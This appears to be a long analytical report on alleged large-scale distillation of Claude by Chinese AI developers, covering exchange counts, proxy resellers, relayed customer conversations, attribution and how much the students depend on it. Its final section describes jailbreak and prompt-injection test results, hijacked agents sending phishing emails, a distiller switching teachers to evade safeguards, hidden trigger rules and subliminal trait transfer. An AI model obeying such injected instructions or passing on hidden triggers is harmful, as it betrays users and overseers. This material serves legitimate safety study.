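| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, especially on agentic tasks and software engineering |
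| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Opus's reasoning, partly on customers' requests |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Opus's reasoning, partly on customers' requests |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning of Opus 4.8, grading and cleaning of training data |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | New training data from customers' saved sessions |

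*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the sum of the September totals at roughly 190 million exchanges. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges come to about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's average and about half of Alibaba's. DeepSeek allegedly collected 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as in the whole campaign Anthropic reported in February.

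All five campaigns collected Claude's reasoning or other detailed working, and several obtained reasoning that Anthropic hides from customers.

The number of exchanges per task varies, though. A model working as an agent may need one exchange for every command it issues, so a single software repair can take dozens. If the average task took 50 exchanges (an invented figure), Alibaba's 151 million would amount to about three million tasks, still about seven times the 430,000 trajectories mentioned earlier.

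Many exchanges also produced no new example to train on. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, the company known outside China as Z.ai. Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. It also used Claude to grade answers it had collected from another American company's model. The totals are therefore a better measure of how heavily these developers used Claude for distillation than of how much training data they obtained.

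### How much did Anthropic find late?

In June, Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba, and in September it attributed over 151 million, more than five times as many. The first count covers April to June, and the second covers May to July. Alibaba may have sent much more traffic after the first count ended, or Anthropic may have missed many exchanges when it made that count.

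Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to the report. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after it stopped. Even at the peak rate, those would have taken about 41 days, so the count would need to have stopped by about 20 June. If it stopped on 5 June, Alibaba would have needed to average 2.2 million exchanges a day for the next eight weeks, including the period when Anthropic was banning its accounts.

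That is possible, but it seems more likely that much of the traffic was already running in May and June and that Anthropic linked it to Alibaba only later. Anthropic has not published daily figures, so outsiders can't tell how much.

The account numbers don't clearly match either. The June letter mentions 25,000 accounts. The September report describes two main pools of accounts but gives a size only for the first, which had nearly 5,000. Alibaba moved its traffic to the second pool soon after Anthropic banned the first. If both disclosures cover the same accounts, the second pool would have had about 20,000, roughly four times as many as the first.

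Some campaigns became public long after they ended. Xiaomi's campaign ran in March and April, but Anthropic did not disclose it until September. A company may find and stop a campaign months before disclosing it, so these delays don't measure how long detection took.

### Resellers and second-hand transcripts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Developers there mostly reach it through proxy services, which Anthropic and the American agencies also call "transfer stations". These services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

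The service spreads the traffic across many accounts, so no single account matters much. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts in the February campaigns, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

An individual account can look ordinary. The June figures for Alibaba average about 1,160 exchanges per account over a period of weeks, which a busy programmer could easily reach. At the later peak, about 3,500 accounts averaged around 850 exchanges a day each, which is much more conspicuous but still possible for someone who runs coding agents all day.

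Some proxy services also save their customers' conversations with Claude, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts to developers as training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used Claude to write the software that processed them. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't have to send Claude any requests itself. This may be why Anthropic gives no exchange count for SenseTime, and the published totals could therefore be too low.

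MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations. The selection fits that explanation, but a reseller might also offer only American models because Chinese customers can get Chinese ones directly. Anthropic's report does not describe any transcripts that MiniMax took from the service.

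### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic alleges that three developers sent it their own customers' conversations. It says some people who sent requests to Moonshot's Kimi models received answers from Claude instead, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it had kept up that rate from May to July, relayed requests would have made up about an eighth of its 23 million exchanges.

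DeepSeek allegedly did the same, but only to selected users who accessed its models through coding tools. Xiaomi's customers got their answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models, but the company saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to gather more material, because most of the traffic began as the trial was ending. However, companies also extend free trials for commercial reasons.

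For a developer, customers' requests are excellent prompts. They are varied and realistic, and they cover the tasks that people want done. For the customers, it meant that a foreign company received whatever they had typed. The conversations that Anthropic describes include:

- footage records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, which a user wanted analysed to see whether one person was behaving abnormally;
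- internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies;
- login details for a Russian government database, from someone working with data from an agency linked to the defence ministry;
- a Chinese city police force's system for comparing people's movements with police records.

Xiaomi's sessions also contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no sign that the sessions included Americans' data. Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaches privacy laws and the developers' own terms of service. It does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

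The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is investigating both companies. Stan quotes Jing Yang, one of the article's reporters, as saying that the regulator summoned all seven developers in Anthropic's report but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples above. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented publicly.

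The investigation does not confirm Anthropic's account, but the regulator is better placed than almost anyone outside Anthropic to find out whether the relaying happened. It can question staff, and the two companies may have records of where their customers' requests went.

### Who was behind the accounts?

A developer that uses a proxy service appears in Anthropic's records as thousands of customers with false names, so Anthropic needs other evidence to identify it. In February, the company said it had attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

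Anthropic's evidence differed for each company. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and found that the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns. For Moonshot, the data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. A link to a named employee is strong evidence if Anthropic read the records correctly. Timing alone is much weaker evidence because competing developers often work on similar things at the same time.

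Shared proxy services make it easier to attribute requests to the wrong developer. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the account alone does not show who wrote a particular request. Anthropic has to look at the requests themselves. Anthropic says that several developers also had Claude help build their training systems, and those requests may well describe what the data is for.

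Because of the same habit, Anthropic's totals may include some ordinary programming work, as may the traffic from the OpenAI accounts linked to DeepSeek. Anthropic labels its totals "distillation attacks" but doesn't explain how it separated them from other work by the same people. Outsiders can't see the account records or estimate how many exchanges Anthropic may have assigned to the wrong company.

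OpenAI has published less about how it identified Moonshot. On 30 September it announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It first saw low-level activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). That is an average of only four prompts per user. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users.

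OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, though it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It published no evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic also accused Moonshot, but the two companies share information about such campaigns, so they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

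### What the American agencies added

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. It accuses DeepSeek and five other companies of together extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The advisory covers four families of teacher models (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok) and includes the disputed claims about DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

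- **Moonshot** allegedly used 18 listed models from mid-2025 onwards, taking GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3.
- **Alibaba** allegedly distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the period in Anthropic's June letter, to improve software engineering and customer service.
- **MiniMax** allegedly used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model.
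- **StepFun**, which Anthropic does not name, allegedly used nine Claude and GPT models for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026.
- **Z.AI**, or Zhipu, allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports.

The agencies describe more ways to access the models than Anthropic does. Besides proxy services, they list cloud providers, aggregators that remove information about the customer, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among teams of developers. They also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, without giving reasons.

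The agencies' account of Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model at the time. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its report involved a model of that class. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, or Anthropic could have left the case out, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies explain the discrepancy.

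The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could download, and one Google image model appears twice, under its official name and its nickname. The list therefore can't be used to count separate offences.

### "A common practice"

The accused companies have said little, and most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

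On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in Global Times, quotes the ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The article adds that the agencies published no evidence.

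Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the same day that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and openness. She asked the United States to stop making false accusations, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik.

The complaint about evidence is largely fair, since neither the agencies nor the companies have released the underlying records. Anthropic and the agencies both write that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to its use without permission and through false accounts, so the argument that distillation is ordinary doesn't answer them. The ministry's quoted statements don't mention the false accounts.

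The ministry also accuses the Americans of a double standard, saying in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some probably have, but several leading Chinese models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, have licences that allow distillation, while Claude's terms do not. The comparison would be closer if the Americans had also broken a Chinese developer's terms.

Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial and political interest in the issue. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. SenseTime was itself among the companies that Anthropic accused in September.

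Some of the scepticism comes from outside China. Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026), a Spanish news article, reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia calls the practice "competition". The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft. AI companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and many writers see little difference between that and what the Chinese developers allegedly did. The companies' past conduct may reasonably affect how much sympathy they get, but it isn't evidence about whether the 190 million exchanges took place.

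## How much do the accused developers depend on distillation?

If the figures in Anthropic's reports are right, Chinese developers distilled Claude on a large scale, but the figures don't measure how much they depended on it. Without Claude, they would have used other teachers, paid human experts or done more reinforcement learning. Their dependence is how much better their released models are than the ones they would have built that way. Nobody has measured this difference, so estimates rest on indirect evidence.

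### Core strategy or head start

American officials make the strongest claims of dependence. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, credits lawful data and better algorithms, according to Chen and Zhang, but their article gives no figures. Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from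 outside.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, is one of the best-known sceptics. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusations, he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in these developers' later-stage training. On the Interconnects podcast that summer, he put the gain at "a few months on a specific domain". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers much. The sceptics have interests too, since Zyphra trains on other models' outputs and Lambert wants distillation to stay legal for American companies.

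Their main argument is about reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce. As a made-up example, suppose a model attempts each problem 16 times and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. It would succeed at least once on only 1.6% of the problems. If training on a teacher's traces raised the chance to 1 in 10, it would succeed at least once on 81%. The traces help a lot at the start, but after that the model improves through its own attempts.

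A developer without a teacher model can generate many attempts, fine-tune on the few correct ones and repeat. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes this as workable but inefficient, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero got close to R1 in mathematics without any traces. The argument that developers can manage without a teacher is weaker for tasks such as legal writing, where no program can check the answer. The Zyphra researcher also thinks the hard part is building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, which developers have to do themselves, though they can ask Claude to help with that too.

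### Converting exchanges into tokens

The agencies infer the importance of distillation partly from its scale, so it helps to know how much text the exchanges contained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The agencies' own description, "billions of tokens across millions of interactions" in MeriTalk's wording, suggests something closer to 1,000. The lower figure is plausible for agents, since a single exchange may contain only one command. This table applies all three assumptions to the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each developer in February and September combined:

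| Developer | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 26.4 million | 26 billion | 264 billion | 660 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.3 million | 12 billion | 123 billion | 306 billion |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |

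These are small amounts next to pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. For Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model, Epoch AI estimates 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training and lists 22 billion active weights. At six operations per active weight per token, that implies

4.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 22 billion) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 1.5 trillion would be about 4% of that.

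But these amounts are very large for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, according to Lambert, and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 used about 4 billion. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, every developer in the table except Zhipu collected more than 4 billion, and Zhipu came close. Distillation on this scale could therefore have shaped how these models reason and use tools, but not replaced the pre-training that gave them most of their knowledge.

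### Small collections with large effects

The totals are a poor guide to the effect on the student, because some exchanges are far more useful than others. In the *s1* experiment, 1,000 well-chosen traces helped a Qwen model almost as much as 59,000 did. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

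According to Lambert's summary, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because developers can have the strongest American models grade their own models' attempts.

Lambert objects that this would be too slow and expensive. He recalls that Thinking Machines Lab's final reinforcement learning run used 20 to 40 million attempts. If 30 million attempts averaged 20,000 tokens each, a grader would have to read 600 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so the grading would cost $4.8 million in input alone, nearly as much as DeepSeek reported for V3's entire final training. If the attempts were five times as long, it would cost $24 million. Grading would also take 30 million requests, more than Anthropic has attributed to any developer except Alibaba.

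But a developer can collect a smaller number of grades from Claude, train its own grader on them and use that for the remaining attempts. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert suggests that DeepSeek may have used its grading requests to start off an internal model in this way, or simply for a small experiment. If 150,000 grades from Claude were enough to train a grader for 30 million attempts, each grade would influence 200 attempts. It is unclear whether such a grader would be good enough, so DeepSeek's small February count doesn't establish whether the effect was large or negligible.

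A large collection of outputs can also be less useful than its size suggests. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Lambert says that developers of fully open models have struggled to improve their training sets by switching to stronger teachers. If a Chinese developer could get nearly the same benefit from an open-weight model, losing access to Claude would do it little harm. But some of those open-weight models may have been trained on Claude's outputs, in which case the developer would still depend on Claude indirectly.

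### Do the heaviest users have the best models?

Anthropic attributed about 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Zhipu, so if volume mattered most, Alibaba should be well ahead of other Chinese developers. But when Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, ranked the developers of open models on the podcast, Lambert put Moonshot and Zhipu at the top, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen close behind. Brand would have added MiniMax to the second group.

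This is only a rough test. The ranking is two people's opinion, and most of the exchanges Anthropic counted took place between May and July, too late for many of them to have affected the ranked models. The February counts avoid the timing problem but cover only three developers. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot but ranked lower. Neither comparison includes data from OpenAI or Google models, or conversations bought from resellers.

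Timing also raises doubts about the agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late for its outputs to have had much effect on K3, though they could help train later models.

### What the time lag shows

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

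The gap has probably been shorter in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. SCSP gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate the 5-point difference equals just over four months. If the highest score now rises 8 points in only four months, the difference equals two and a half months. These scores predate GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, so the gap may have widened since. Lambert also warns that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look closer than they are.

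A lag of about four months is consistent with distillation, since a developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers and then train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example length for a training run. But developers who copy only ideas also lag by several months. A small academic team that knew only some high-level details of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. Several AI companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

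The size of the gap over time doesn't simply track the distillation campaigns either. By SCSP's approximate readings of the index, the gap was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened before or soon after late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. The gap then grew while, according to the agencies, the campaigns were under way. But it might have grown more without them, and developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

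Other measures give different results. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up* finds that with each generation, open models have caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous generation. It attributes this to both reverse engineering and distillation, and doesn't separate their effects.

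### How much computing does distillation save?

Epoch AI comes closest to estimating the overall effect of distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed to reach broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A threefold cut, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about threefold.

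The evidence for this is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of its methods, so it can't account for all of the improvement. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's mini models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. But OpenAI has full access to its own models, including their probabilities and hidden reasoning, so a developer collecting text through proxy services would probably save less.

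Distillation can also help a developer that is short of chips. Generating training data takes a lot of computing, and a developer that gets its data from Claude uses Anthropic's processors for that work. Lambert thinks this is especially useful to Chinese companies that have money but can't buy enough chips. This is a form of dependence, but more chips would reduce it.

### Can a follower get ahead?

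The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation mainly helps developers catch up, and that they need their own innovations to get ahead.

Lambert replies that student models sometimes overtake their teachers. He recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. The example shows that a student can pass its teacher, but because Anthropic had full access to both models, it doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

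Kimi K3 is a more relevant case. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, its developer, collected reasoning from Opus models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but the results suggest that a model can outperform one from the family it allegedly learned from and still trail the best American model.

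Staying close to American developers may also get harder, because they can keep their best models to themselves and use them to speed up their own research. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with American AI may be widening. But catching up cheaply through distillation leaves a developer more money for its own research, which could still help it get ahead later.

### The missing experiment

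Brand described an experiment that would measure the effect. A developer would train two versions of a model with the same pre-training and reinforcement learning. One would be fine-tuned on 10 million tokens from the latest Claude, and the other on the same amount from an open model two generations older. He doubts that a Chinese developer would publish the results, because it would have to reveal how it extracted Claude's reasoning.

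Anthropic could run much of this experiment itself. It has the reasoning traces and could download a Chinese open-weight base model to train on them. A third version, trained on the base model's own correct answers, would show how much any outside teacher adds. All three versions would need the full reinforcement learning stage, which might erase an early lead. Anthropic would have to guess at the Chinese developer's methods, but it could publish the final scores without releasing the traces.

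Outsiders would also need to know how many tokens a real model's developer took from each teacher, and at which stage it used them, to apply the result to that model. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several other things that Chinese developers get from the United States, including smuggled chips and purchased training environments. A developer's records would help separate the effects of these from the effects of distillation.

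A lasting loss of access would also test how much these developers depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have more data of their own. If that is right, Moonshot and Zhipu should lose ground to Alibaba and Xiaomi.

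## Do safeguards pass to the student along with the ability?

Companies that object to unauthorised distillation also argue that it is unsafe, because the student gets the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source model's safety training, and Anthropic writes that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". Neither published measurements. Tests of real student models suggest that some caution passes to them, though unevenly, and that a lot depends on what the student's developer does afterwards.

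### Safeguards inside and outside the model

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes model-level safeguards, which training builds into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which a developer runs around the model. Anthropic's system-level safeguards include classifiers that look for dangerous requests, identity checks for some customers, and account bans. None of these safeguards are in the text that a distiller saves, so anyone who wants the same protection for the student has to build it.

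*DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and says that DeepSeek's separate risk control system raises it to a superior standard. People who download R1 get the model without that system.

Refusals are different because they are text, so a student can learn them like any other answer. But coding and mathematics problems rarely lead to refusals, and many builders remove those that do appear, as Nomic did for GPT4All. If one answer in 1,000 were a refusal (an invented rate), a training set of 800,000 answers would contain 800 refusals and 799,200 answers that do what the user asked, before any filtering.

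The teacher's safeguards can still limit what a distiller collects. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

### What a student can pick up

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The teachers followed the rule almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of the rule, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. This fits the earlier point about sampling, since a rare behaviour appears in the text only if the prompts bring it out.

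Broader tendencies pass more easily. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. Some answers came from a teacher that accepted risks to people for practical benefits, and others from a teacher that avoided such risks. When the students later had to weigh such risks against benefits, they leaned the same way as their teachers. A student could therefore become more or less cautious by training on answers that don't mention safety.

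### DeepSeek's students compared with the originals

The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are useful test cases because their origin is undisputed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1, their teacher, had not had extensive safety training and finds some evidence that it was much less safe than V3.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-weight student with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had fine-tuned to make it. These are the percentages of cases in which each model behaved safely:

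| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Requests to trick a victim into a scam | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Prompt injection (attempts to override the model's instructions) | 74.9 | 61.0 |

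The student did worse on five of the six tests, so the paper overstates the result by calling the decline consistent. When both models gave unsafe answers, the student's were more helpful to the person asking. The student's reasoning traces were less safe than its final answers. R1, which reasons in the same way, sometimes worked out how to do something harmful before refusing.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students on Chinese questions. The team, from the telecoms company China Unicom, also gave the students extra safety training and tested them again. These are the average percentages:

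| Measure | Original models | R1 students | Students after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Refused risky questions | 60.7 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Answered risky questions responsibly | 55.6 | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| Gave harmful replies | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation made the models less safe overall, although harmful replies fell by almost half. Their comparison is also flawed because, for five of the six students, the baseline was a version that Alibaba or Meta had already trained as an assistant, while DeepSeek lists a plain pre-trained model as the starting point. Those five students can't have lost safety training that their starting models never had. They still refused between 59% and 63% of the risky questions, and probably learned much of this behavior from R1's examples.

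The team compared only the 70-billion-weight Llama student with its actual starting model, Llama 3.3. On the Chinese questions, the student's refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and its harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, though it became worse at recognising risky content. It was therefore more careful than Llama 3.3 when answering risky questions in Chinese, but less careful on most of Zhou and colleagues' tests. R1's own behaviour may explain the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues' averages imply that R1 gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the Chinese questions.

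### Is distillation to blame?

Almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even if the training examples are harmless. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened to Llama 3.3. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students better at the tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the standard text placed around each request during training, made the problem worse.

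To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers would need to fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with the teacher's answers and one with answers written by people. If both copies lost their refusals equally, the cause would be fine-tuning in general. Neither Zhou's team nor Zhang's ran this experiment.

Developers can also repair much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues' extra training used about 50,000 examples, some about safety and some about reasoning, and left the students safer on average than the original models on every measure in the table. The students lost little ability: the largest drop was 4.1 points, on the programming test, and some mathematics and science scores rose. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples to make the students, about 16 times as many, so a developer that releases a student with weak safeguards has usually chosen not to strengthen them.

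### American government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique. The American models tested for comparison answered 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

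CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring but reported only on its abilities and costs. The July report on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 covers V4's safeguards, using V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and did not state a malicious purpose.

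Later that month, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of the evaluations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders.

These results don't show why the models behave as they do. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot of distilling Claude, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of each model's training data came from a teacher model. In the July report's safeguard tests, CAISI also left the American companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone hosting them privately would. This is a fair comparison of what users get by default, but some of the gap comes from the filters rather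 than from what the models learned.

### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning affects performance on nearly every task. If so, a provider that blocked every dangerous answer could still pass on part of the ability through harmless ones.

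Anthropic did not name the teacher or the students, give test scores, or say how many exchanges it used or how little of their content was about biology or hacking. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the students became slightly more useful or a serious threat. Anthropic may have safety reasons for withholding some of them, but it also has an interest in making distillation look dangerous.

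The claim is plausible. Other researchers have found that training on harmless material can improve a model's abilities in related dangerous fields. The coding students in *OpenThoughts-Agent* improved greatly on a held-out medical test. However, facts transfer less easily than methods, so a student would probably gain most where its base model already had the specialist knowledge.

K3 does well on general benchmarks but worse on cyberattacks. On the exploit-building tests, it never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* speculates that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. If so, general exchanges pass on only part of the ability. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, though, because K3 still outscored GLM-5.2 on the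 exploit-building tests, 32% to 24%.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have no connection with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

1. Instruct a model to love cats, and use it as the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
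3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
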